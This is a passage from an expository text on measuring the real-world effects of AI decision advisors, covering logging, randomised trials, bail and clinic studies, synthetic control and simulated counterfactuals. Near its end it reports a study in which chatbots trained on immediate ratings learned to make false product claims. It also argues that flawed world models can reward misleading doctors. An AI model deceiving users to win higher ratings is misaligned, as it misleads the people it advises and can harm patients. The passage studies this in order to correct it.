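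Direct effects can be negative too. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists alarm fatigue among the effects of deployment. With alarm fatigue, a warning about one patient may reduce the attention staff pay to the next. A patient's outcome then also depends on the recommendations made for other patients, which even Y(r,d) leaves out.

If the advisor always gives the same advice for the same record, more data won't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the patient's condition. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proves that when a prediction is a deterministic function of the record, the log isn't enough to identify how the prediction itself changes the outcome. If every severe patient gets the warning and no mild patient does, the effects of the warning and of severity always appear together. The proof allows exceptions where some mismatch between the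 record and the prediction separates the two effects. Otherwise, the advice has to vary among patients with the same record.

### What to record

A hospital can repair some of this damage by keeping better logs, but it has to start when it introduces the advisor, because most of the missing facts can't be reconstructed later.

| What to log | What it makes possible | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
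| Advice shown, model version and time | Separating advised cases from others when retraining | Similar patients who all got the same advice |
| Probability of each recommendation | Estimating the value of the advice despite overrides | The separate effect of the treatment |
| Doctor's decision before seeing the advice | Finding the decisions that the advice changed | Why the doctor then did or didn't switch |
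| Every input that earlier versions used | Adjusting for features that a new version drops | Options that doctors no longer choose |
| Monitoring and other care | Estimating part of the direct effect | Changes in effort or expectations |

The probability of the advice is useful because the advisor, unlike the doctor, chooses using only X and perhaps a random number. Writing p(r|x) for the probability of showing recommendation r, the average of

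1{R = r} × Y / p(r|X)

over all patients estimates E[Y(r, D(r))], the average outcome if every doctor received r and responded as usual. The estimate needs no assumption about U, because U didn't influence R. It also counts direct effects and overrides as part of the result. It needs overlap in the advice, so an advisor that never varies its advice can't provide it.

The doctor's first decision, recorded before the advice is shown, also helps the hospital see whether the advice changed the prescription. In the example with 200 overrides, suppose the log shows that doctors had already chosen A for the 800 patients and B for the 200. Then the advice changed no prescriptions. The 0.85 survival among patients whose doctors "followed" the advice reflects agreement, and unless the advice had a direct effect, survival across all 1,000 patients would have been 0.80 without an advisor. The first decision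 also reflects some of what the doctor saw in the patient, so comparing patients with the same record and the same first decision removes part of the confounding. However, asking for a first decision may alter the results, because a doctor who has already written down B may be less likely to switch to A.

A silent trial collects the first decision without this problem. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026) proposes one for PROMETHEUS, its prototype for recommending and allocating health interventions to patients. At first, the prototype's output wouldn't affect care. The developers would then track how often clinicians agree with the recommendations and why they override them. A silent trial yields only Y(0,d), so it can't show how doctors will respond once the advice affects care.

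*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) says that recording all the care that follows a score is often impractical, particularly in British healthcare settings without the necessary digital systems. The paper argues instead for a hold-out set, a group of patients cared for without the score, whose outcomes show the current risk in its absence. Those patients give up any benefit the score would have brought them. But records of advised patients cannot supply these outcomes, so a hospital may have to randomise who receives advice.

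## Randomised trials of advice, and decisions made only once

Randomisation protects a comparison from bias caused by unrecorded facts, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how ill a patient looks. Trials of an advisor can randomise different things, and that choice determines which question the trial can answer.

| What chance decides | What the trial estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
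| The treatment | The value of any policy that uses only recorded facts | What doctors would do with advice |
| Whether the doctor sees the advice | The effect of giving this advice to these doctors | How a different advisor would perform |
| Which advice the doctor sees | The value of any advisor that chooses among these recommendations | The effect of the treatment, if the advice also has direct effects |

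Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples chooses between A and B by coin toss. Survival is 0.775 on A and 0.70 on B, whether or not anyone recorded severity. If severity was recorded, the same data can evaluate any rule that uses it, including one written years later. But the doctors take no part in these choices, so the trial doesn't show how they would respond to advice.

Now suppose the hospital shows doctors the recommendation "A" for a random half of its patients and shows nothing for the rest. Without advice, 745 patients in 1,000 survive. With it, doctors switch half of the patients who would have received B to A (200 mild and 50 severe cases per 1,000 patients), and 15 more survive, for a total of 760. The gain of 0.015 is the effect of giving this advice to these doctors. It is much smaller than the 0.075 difference between the two drugs because most patients got the drug they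 would have received without the advice.

The hospital could also randomly show "A" for some patients and "B" for others. If it records the probabilities, the weighting described earlier gives the value of any advisor that chooses between the two. A later advisor has to present its recommendations in the same way, though, or doctors may respond differently.

### The patients whose treatment changes

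Let Z be 1 if the doctor sees the recommendation and 0 otherwise. The advisor computes R for every patient, so the hospital can check in both groups how often the option taken, D, matches it. With two options, the average gain for patients whose treatment the advice changed is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (P(D = R | Z = 1) − P(D = R | Z = 0))

In the example, this is 0.015 / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.06, which is the correct average, since 200 patients gained 0.05 each and 50 gained 0.10 each. Economists call this average the local average treatment effect. The calculation is the same as for two doctors who prescribe A at different rates, except that the advice is now the instrument.

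The formula works because patients who would get the same treatment whatever the value of Z add nothing to the difference in survival. It requires several conditions. Z must be random, the advice must change some decisions and affect outcomes only through them, and doctors must never reject an option because the advisor recommended it.

As with the two doctors, the result can be badly wrong if the advice affects survival directly or if some doctors react against it. For example, if the advice also prompted extra checks that saved five more patients in 1,000, the formula would give 0.08 instead of 0.06. The overall difference in survival would still be a valid estimate of the advice's total effect.

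### Why trials of advice need so many patients

If advice changes 10% of decisions, and each change adds 5 percentage points to the patient's chance of survival, overall survival rises by only 0.5 points. Take a rise from 77.5% to 78%, with the usual 80% power and 5% test. The number of patients needed in each arm is

n = 7.84 × (0.775 × 0.225 + 0.780 × 0.220) / 0.005² ≈ 108,000

A trial that randomised the treatment itself would need about 1,090 patients per arm to detect the 5-point gain. Randomising the advice instead dilutes that gain tenfold. Because the required sample size grows with the square of the dilution, a trial of the advice would need about 109,000 patients per arm. A hospital group with 20,000 suitable patients a year would need almost 11 years to enrol both arms.

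Investigators can reduce the number by asking doctors for a decision first and enrolling only the patients for whom the advisor disagrees. Suppose it disagrees in a fifth of cases and doctors then switch half the time, so that the advice still changes 10% of all decisions. Among the enrolled patients, it changes half, and survival rises by 2.5 points. The trial then needs about 4,200 patients per arm, whom the hospital can find by screening 42,000. (As before, asking for a first decision may affect how readily doctors change their minds.)

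Other features of these trials increase the required sample size. A doctor who sees advice for some patients may apply what they learn to the others, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Investigators can avoid this by randomising doctors instead of patients, but patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. This multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 91 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.01, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large.

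### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report early results from what they believe is the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score for judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, based on age and criminal history. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

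Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors couldn't steer cases into one group. The analysis covers only the first arrest of each of 1,891 people.

| | PSA not shown (943) | PSA shown (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
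| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what happened later. The judge issued 705 signature bonds in each group, but the PSA shifted decisions in both directions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same trial, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended bail, seeing the recommendation raised the share of cases in which the judge set bail from 43% to 52%. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation lowered that share from 15% to 11%.

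The 1,891 cases are too few to estimate the effect of those changed decisions precisely. New crime was 0.7 percentage points lower with the PSA, and agreement was 5.6 points higher, so the formula above gives a rough estimate that following the recommendation lowers the risk of a new crime by 12 points. But the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 83 points to an increase of about 60, even if the 5.6 is exact. The PSA might also have affected new crime without changing whether the judge followed the recommendation. The arrested person probably didn't know whether the judge had seen the PSA, but Imai and colleagues note that it could have influenced other conditions of release, such as monitoring.

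They also ask whether the judge became stricter with the right people. They divide cases into safe (no new crime either way), risky (a new crime either way) and preventable (a new crime only if released). If detention never causes crime, the PSA can change the number of new crimes only through preventable cases, so the change in their detention rate is

(P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 1)) / (share of preventable cases)

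where Y = 1 means a new crime. Nobody knows the share of preventable cases, but it is positive, so a fall in crime would show that the judge detained more of these people. Estimating the size of the change requires ignorability, which is doubtful here because the judge also had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. Under that assumption, the PSA may have made the judge more lenient with women, and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

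*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, which enrolled cases until the end of 2019. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But a new crime followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and there were no significant differences in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

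Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, and regard neither as certain. The first is that the PSA's scores distinguished poorly between people who later missed court and people who didn't. The second is that bail made little difference, because only about 5% of those arrested would change their behaviour because of it. If the PSA changes 5.6% of decisions and 5% of the people concerned respond, it changes behaviour in at most 28 cases in 10,000. Detecting a change of that size would take around 400,000 cases per group. So the trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out a very small one.

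### Comparing errors that nobody can count

A judge can make two kinds of error. The first is releasing someone who then commits a crime, which is recorded. The second is demanding bail from someone who would have committed no crime if released on a signature bond, an outcome that is never observed. The total number of errors is therefore unknown, both for the judge alone and for the judge with the PSA, but Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a trial identifies the difference between the two totals.

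Because chance decided when the judge saw the PSA, the share of people who would commit no crime if released is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. These people either receive a signature bond, which is a correct decision, or needless bail. If the first number rises, the second must fall by the same amount:

change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases)

Imai and colleagues' counts illustrate this. Of all cases, 22.4% ended in release and a new crime without the PSA, and 21.3% with it. Correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points, although its level is unknown. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use slightly updated data and adjust for the facts on record, also find no significant change. (One step of the proof in their 2025 journal version has the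 wrong sign, but the theorem is correct.)

The same argument can't determine how well the PSA would do alone, because it never made the final decision. In the group where the judge didn't see it, the PSA recommended release for 89 people from whom the judge demanded bail. For each of them, the PSA was wrong and the judge was right if the person would have committed a crime on release, and the reverse if not. The difference in errors between the PSA and the judge could therefore lie anywhere in a range 178 cases wide, or 19 percentage points. The other group had only 70 such people, and combining the two groups narrows the range to about 15 points.

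A range this wide can still favour one side. The judge also released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and their outcomes are on record. If fewer than 53 of them had committed a new crime, the judge would have made fewer errors than the PSA whatever the 89 would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the PSA alone would impose considerably more needless bail than the judge. In the journal version of their paper, the judge is clearly better on new crime if one needless bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release that leads to a crime. The PSA was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

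This method can evaluate an advisor that no judge ever saw, if someone can compute its recommendations for the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. Its choices, too, would have led to more needless bail than the judge's. The test used one prompt and a model that is now old, and the model did not have the police account or the lawyers' remarks. All these results use only about 40% of the trial's cases.

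Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the measure of error. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would commit the same crime on bail. If Griffin and colleagues are right that few people respond to bail, most of the "correct" bail decisions prevented no crime. Measuring whether a decision helped would require knowing what the same person would do both on bail and on a signature bond.

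### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested a language model by measuring patient outcomes. The trial took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks their notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

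The investigators randomised the clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, because an officer couldn't realistically switch between the two. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |

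The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The difference wasn't statistically significant (95% interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment could reverse the direction because randomising 103 officers left the two groups of patients unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 73% of patients saw an officer with the tool, and at another only 13% did. If failures were more common at clinics where more officers had the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was, an example of Simpson's paradox. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the evidence is weaker because the direction of the overall result depends on the adjustment.

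The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 10,800 patients per arm to reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more to account for the grouping of patients by officer. This trial had fewer than 4,700. It therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, and Agweyu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

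The tool had a clearer effect on the visit notes. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. This improvement is the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the tool comments on the same notes that the experts graded, so the higher grades may partly reflect better record-keeping. There was no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in treatment for high blood pressure. An advisor rewarded for the experts' grades would have appeared to succeed, even though patients' results would have given it almost no signal to train on.

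Officers often didn't follow the advice fully. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Better training for the officers might therefore have produced a different result.

Michigan Public describes an officer who says the tool helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home. If she is right, the benefit was large, but it might not appear in a 14-day measure of treatment failure. Her claim about what she would have done is about a counterfactual, and a trial can test such claims only on average.

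### Random advice and the people in the trial

Withholding advice from a control group is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the advice helps, since patients in that group receive the care they would have had anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this design also works where the law requires a human to decide. Choosing the advice at random is harder to justify, because some doctors will see a recommendation that the advisor rates as worse. Investigators can limit the risk by randomising only between options that experts consider reasonable, such as two thresholds for starting vasopressin, and by leaving doctors free to overrule the advice. Doctors should also know that some of the advice is random, but knowing this may make them trust it less and so change the responses that the trial measures.

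Adaptive designs reduce the number of people who get the worse option by changing the assignment probabilities as results arrive. In a fixed trial with 1,090 patients on each of two treatments, one with 75% survival and the other with 80%, about 55 more patients die than if everyone had received the better treatment. If an adaptive design gives the better treatment to four-fifths of the 2,180 patients, that number falls to about 22. But the smaller group on the worse treatment makes the comparison less precise, and the chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 59%.

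An adaptive design suits a rare disease better than a common one, because its lower power does more harm when the result affects more later patients. Suppose that if the trial misses the difference, every later patient gets the worse treatment. With 1,000 later patients, the lower power leads to about 10 extra deaths on average, fewer than the 33 that the adaptive design prevented. With 100,000 later patients, it leads to about 1,000.

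Adaptation also requires results to arrive quickly, which makes it a poor fit for five-year survival. And if patients admitted late in the trial are healthier, the treatment that most of them receive will look better than it is. To correct for this, the investigators have to record the probability that applied to each patient and compare patients from the same period. Many set a minimum, such as 10%, so that no option disappears before there is enough evidence against it. An independent committee can also stop the trial early if one option turns out to be clearly harmful. (Some randomness has another use, because nobody can check a forecast about an option that is never chosen.)

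### Laws that only one government passes

A government can sometimes test a policy in randomly chosen districts first. But a national law on tobacco or bank deposits usually applies to everyone at once, so there is only one case and no control group. The synthetic control method instead builds a comparison from places that didn't pass the law.

In November 1988, voters in California approved Proposition 99, which raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The economists Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller estimated its effect in a well-known study published in 2010. No single state resembled California closely enough, so they looked for a weighted average of states that did. They excluded states with large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own, which left 38. They then chose weights, none negative and all adding up to 1,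 so that the average matched California's cigarette sales and other characteristics before the law. The estimate of sales without the law in a later year t is

Ŷ(t) = Σ w_j Y_j(t)

where Y_j(t) is the sales per person in state j and w_j is its weight. The result, called synthetic California, was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. By 2000, the real California was selling about 26 fewer packs per person each year than the synthetic one.

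To judge whether chance could explain this gap, the economists repeated the calculation for each of the other 38 states as if it had passed the law in 1988. California's gap was the largest of the 39 relative to the error in the weighted fit before the law. If the law had done nothing and the states were otherwise comparable, California would have had a 1 in 39 (2.6%) chance of ranking first. For a country with only ten suitable comparison countries, this test could never give a probability below 1 in 11, however large the law's effect.

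The method assumes that the weighted states would have kept tracking California if it had not passed the law. A good match over many earlier years makes this more believable but can't prove it, because another event in 1989 might have affected California alone. The choice of comparison states can also change the estimate.

The law must not affect the comparison states either. Suppose Californians had avoided the tax by buying an average of one pack a year each in Nevada instead of at home. California had about 25 times as many people, so sales in Nevada would have risen by 25 packs per resident. Nevada makes up 23% of synthetic California, so this adds almost 6 packs per person there, while real sales in California fall by 1. The estimated effect of the law grows by nearly 7 packs per person, although nobody smokes less. National laws can also affect other countries through trade, migration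 or imitation. And if many governments use the same advisor and all follow the same recommendation at once, no comparison countries remain.

Even a perfect estimate compares the law only with not having it. It doesn't show whether a tax of 50 cents would have worked better, so an advisor rewarded on the 26-pack estimate could have recommended the second-best policy.

Another approach is to score an advisor over many decisions, such as 100 recommendations to different governments about taxes, roads and schools. If researchers randomly choose which governments see the advice, the average difference in results between those that see it and those that don't is a fair estimate of the advisor's value across that mix of decisions. But this doesn't show whether any particular law was a good idea, and it requires a common scale for outcomes as different as road deaths and exam results.

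The average can also hide how the advice performs on the decisions that matter most. Suppose the advice improves 99 small decisions by 1 unit each and makes one national law worse by 200 units. The advice helped in 99% of the decisions but left the governments 101 units worse off in total. A government that wants advice on its next national law needs to know how the advisor performs on laws of that size, but only one of the 100 decisions was that large.

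## Simulated outcomes for the options not taken

A simulator can run both treatments on the same imaginary patient, so it can supply the outcome that a hospital never observes. If an advisor wrote eight recommendations for one case, the simulator could score each one, and the group comparisons that work for maths answers would then work for treatments. A government could likewise test a tax many times before passing it. Some simulators consist of equations that experts wrote from physiology or economics. Others are world models, which learn from data to predict the results of an action. With either kind, the reward comes from the simulator rather than a real patient, so the advisor also learns the simulator's mistakes.

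People use simulators to answer two different questions. The first is how patients like this one would fare on treatment B. The answer is an average over everything the record leaves out, and it is enough to calculate a policy's value. The second is how this particular patient, who got treatment A and died, would have fared on B. This answer has to take the death into account, because it is evidence about the patient that the record didn't contain. A family that suspects a mistake wants the second answer, and so does an engineer who needs to tell bad advice from bad luck. A simulator can produce both answers, but experiments can check only the average.

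### What would have happened to this patient

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes the usual way to compute what would have happened in a single case under another option. The method requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine the exact outcome from the record, the option and the unrecorded facts U. It has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

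Take the severe patients from the hospital example, who survive with probability 0.60 on A and 0.50 on B. In a simple model, U is a frailty score that falls at random between 0 and 1. A patient survives on A if U is at most 0.60, and on B if U is at most 0.50. Now one of these patients gets A and dies. Abduction uses the death to update what we believe about U:

P(u | x, A, died) = P(died | x, A, u) × P(u | x) / P(died | x, A)

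This patient died on A, and only patients with U above 0.60 die on A, so this patient's U was above 0.60. The action step changes the treatment in the model from A to B and keeps U the same. The prediction step then reruns the model. Nobody with U above 0.60 survives on B, so the patient would have died on B too.

In a rival model, B works differently and saves frail patients, so a patient survives on B if U is above 0.50.

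| Model | Survival on A | Survival on B | The patient who died on A, if given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B saves the robust | 0.60 | 0.50 | Dies |
| B saves the frail | 0.60 | 0.50 | Survives |

Both models predict the same result for every trial of A against B, however large, but they imply opposite answers about this patient. The data are only slightly more informative about a patient who survived on A. Among 500 severe patients, 300 survive on A, and A may have saved between 50 and 250 of them. The chance that it saved any particular survivor is therefore between 1/6 and 5/6.

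*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of models to prove that a world model trained only on what happened, however large the model or its dataset, cannot determine what would have happened in a single case under another action. Models that generate outcomes from random noise have the same limit. Such a model can infer the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it to simulate another action, but relabeling the noise separately for each action can change the simulated outcome without changing any prediction that can be tested against data.

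Monotonicity is the assumption that if A is better than B on average, it is never worse for anyone. This rules out the model in which B saves the frail, and means the chance that A saved a survivor is 1/6. Oberst and Sontag call the assumption plausible but untestable. It is hard to defend for two drugs with different side effects.

### More than two possible outcomes

Monotonicity applies to outcomes with two values, such as survival. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four values, which might represent a patient's possible conditions the next morning.

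| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability on B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to simulate this is to lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point U. A patient on A who ended up in condition 2 must have had U between 0.25 and 0.50. On B, the same U leads to condition 3 if the programmer laid out the conditions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to condition 4 if the order was 1, 2, 4, 3. The programmer's choice of order therefore changes the simulated outcome, even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. Condition 3 is also an odd result, because switching to B makes it less likely and leaves condition 2 just as likely.

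Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with an assumption they call counterfactual stability. If the patient ended up in condition i, B could have led to condition j instead only if switching to B multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. Here the multipliers are 1 for condition 2, 0.83 for condition 3 and 2.5 for condition 4, so under B the patient would have ended up in condition 2 or 4.

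To get probabilities for these two, they use a Gumbel-max model. It draws an independent random number g for each condition, from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the condition with the largest value of

log(probability of the condition) + g

is the one that occurs. For the single-case answer, the program draws numbers that are consistent with what happened on A, keeps them, and replaces A's probabilities with B's. In this example the patient would have stayed in condition 2 with probability 0.77 and reached condition 4 with probability 0.23.

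Engineers can attach a Gumbel-max model to any simulator with a fixed list of states, which explains much of its popularity. But no data distinguish it from the line model, so the figure of 0.77 depends on a choice that the data can't support. (It can also mislead when applied to the individual tokens of a language model's output, as Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, because "2" may mean "hide" in one situation and "attack" in another.)

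*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates a range that covers all the compatible causal models instead of choosing one. In its framework, each value of U corresponds to a list of what would happen next from every state under every option. With two options, two states allow 16 such lists and ten states allow 10²⁰, which is too many for a computer to search. The paper derives formulas that give the limits of the range directly and allow for sampling error in the simulator's estimated probabilities.

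Without further assumptions, these ranges are often wide, sometimes running from 0 to 1, and they get wider over several decisions. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability, and also that seeing an outcome under one option never makes that outcome less likely under another. Their program then looks for the smallest set of changed decisions that would have led to a good result under every remaining model. In their sepsis illustration, changing one dose might seem enough to have prevented a bad outcome if the estimated probabilities were exact, but not under other probabilities that the same data support. If both assumptions hold, checking every remaining model protects a reviewer from blaming a single dose on weak evidence.

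### Reusing the luck that occurred

Physics sometimes supplies an assumption that is easier to defend. *Counterfactual World Models* considers a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. An ordinary world model can predict only where the boat would end up on average over all possible currents. Once the boat has arrived somewhere, its position reveals how far the current pushed it, and the paper reuses that information:

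estimate for the other heading = observed outcome + (average prediction for the other heading − average prediction for the heading taken)

The simulated outcome is exact if the current would have moved the boat by the same amount on any heading. More generally, the paper proves that if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, the error as a share of the variation caused by the disturbance shrinks with the square of the time step.

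The researchers could test this because they used simulators, which let them replay the same current with a different heading and see the true alternative. Their models worked from rendered images. On four simulated systems, the predictions explained 86–96% of the variance in the true alternative outcomes, up from 38–46%. On a fifth, an underwater vehicle, they explained 90–94%, but with sixteen times more data. The researchers also tested whether the method could find an action that would have reached a goal the original action missed. It did so in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that knew the simulator's exact equations but hadn't seen the outcome.

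The method failed where the paper's theory predicts, for example when objects collide or when the disturbance scales the action, as a worn motor does. Both failures matter in medicine. Suppose a patient's blood pressure reaches 62 on A, and the expected averages are 70 on A and 75 on B. The formula gives 62 + (75 − 70) = 67 on B. But if the pressure was low because this patient's blood vessels respond weakly to such drugs, the disturbance scales the dose, and the estimate of 67 is unreliable. Death is an abrupt change, like a collision. If average survival for severe patients is 0.60 on A and 0.50 on B, the formula gives a severe patient who died on A a survival of 0 + (0.50 − 0.60) = −0.10 on B, which is impossible. The predictions used in the formula also need ignorability and overlap to show the effect of changing the action.

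Training an advisor doesn't require the true single-case answer. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use single-case outcomes as the baseline in the policy gradient. After the real outcome Y, the program draws another option D′ from the advisor's own probabilities, estimates the outcome Y′ that the same patient would have had under D′, and makes the update

(Y − Y′) ∇log π(D|X)

A baseline must not depend on the option taken. This one meets that condition because U has the same distribution whichever option the advisor draws. According to the paper, any causal model compatible with the averages will therefore work.

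The two models of the severe patients show why. With an advisor that chooses A half the time, the ordinary baseline of 0.55 gives an average push of 0.025 towards A, with a variance of 0.061. Using single-case outcomes from either model as the baseline gives the same average push, but the variance is 0.012 with the model in which B saves the robust and 0.112 with the model in which B saves the frail. The choice of baseline here affects how many patients the training needs, but not what the advisor eventually learns. However, both models have the correct average survival on A and B. If a model gets those averages wrong, its baseline can push the advisor in the wrong direction.

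Kim, Abbasov and colleagues train such models on pairs of runs that share the same randomness, such as those produced by restarting a software agent. Where no such pairs exist, they infer the randomness from an ordinary world model. They prove that the paired approach needs less data than an ordinary world model when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effect of the action. This may be true in a hospital, but a hospital can't produce the pairs.

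### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

World models can also correct a fault in human ratings. Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers and compared two kinds of rating. A simulated customer rated the advice either right after the conversation or after seeing a world model's simulation of what happened following the purchase.

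Each task offered three products, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot could see the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the world model. The smaller chatbots were trained on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. Liang and colleagues defined true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, utility was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

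As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that televisions had 8K resolution. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both measures, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. After deciding, the participants learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement.

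| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, but the difference in utility is large. A company that collected only the ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. However, the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the purchases were pretend, so they cost the buyers nothing.

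Liang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the method works even if the world model is inaccurate. Its errors, they argue, are independent of what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort anything. To see what this requires, let s stand for the relevant facts, such as the television's real resolution, and let u(s, d) be the user's utility from option d. The two ratings are roughly

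immediate rating = Σ_s b(s | message) u(s, d)

rating after simulation = Σ_s w(s) u(s, d)

where b is what the user believes after reading the chatbot's message and w is what the world model predicts. A message that makes the user too hopeful raises the immediate rating. It doesn't appear in w, so once the user has chosen d, further exaggeration earns nothing.

This holds only if w is independent of the message. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, but w would stop being independent if engineers later retrained the world model on the chatbot's text. Even if w is independent, a charming message could still earn a better score, because in their design the rater considers the conversation as well as the outcome.

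Even with complete independence, the message still influences which option the user chooses. Suppose a world model correctly predicts 60% survival for severe patients on A but predicts 80% on B, where the truth is 50%. The advisor then receives 0.20 more reward when the doctor gives B instead of A. If an honest account of B would lead the doctor to choose A, training will reward a dishonest one, and ten more of every 100 such patients will die. So an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to oversell a choice the user has already made, but leaves an incentive to mislead the user into choosing the option it overrates. Both incentives disappear only if the world model ranks the options correctly, which was easy in the shopping task because the correct ranking follows from a list of product features.

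### Simulated patients who are never treated

Developers have begun to train medical advisors on simulated patients at a large scale. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on 57,000 invented cases. Another language model plays the patient, and a consultation can run to 60 messages and eight uses of a record-keeping tool. In one case, a woman with swollen lips suspects an allergy. If asked about medication, she mentions "a blood pressure pill", but she names it only if the advisor asks. Other simulated patients are uncooperative or try to manipulate the advisor.

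An automated grader scores each consultation on diagnosis, management, screening, communication, documentation and style, and penalises unsafe behaviour. With difficult patients, the share of consultations that scored well on diagnosis rose from 81% to 88%, and the rate of missed warning signs fell by 31%. In a blinded comparison, clinicians preferred the trained advisor's work in 87.6% of 97 cases.

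These rewards measure the advisor's conduct, not what happens to patients. The simulator supplies the patient's half of the conversation, and the consultation ends once the advisor has documented its plan, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the woman's swelling goes down. The case fixes the diagnosis in advance, so the grader can check the advisor's diagnosis much as it would check a maths answer, but it can only compare the management plan with the good practice described in its rubric. The training can therefore teach an advisor the important skill of asking the right questions, but it contains no information about which of two accepted treatments works better.

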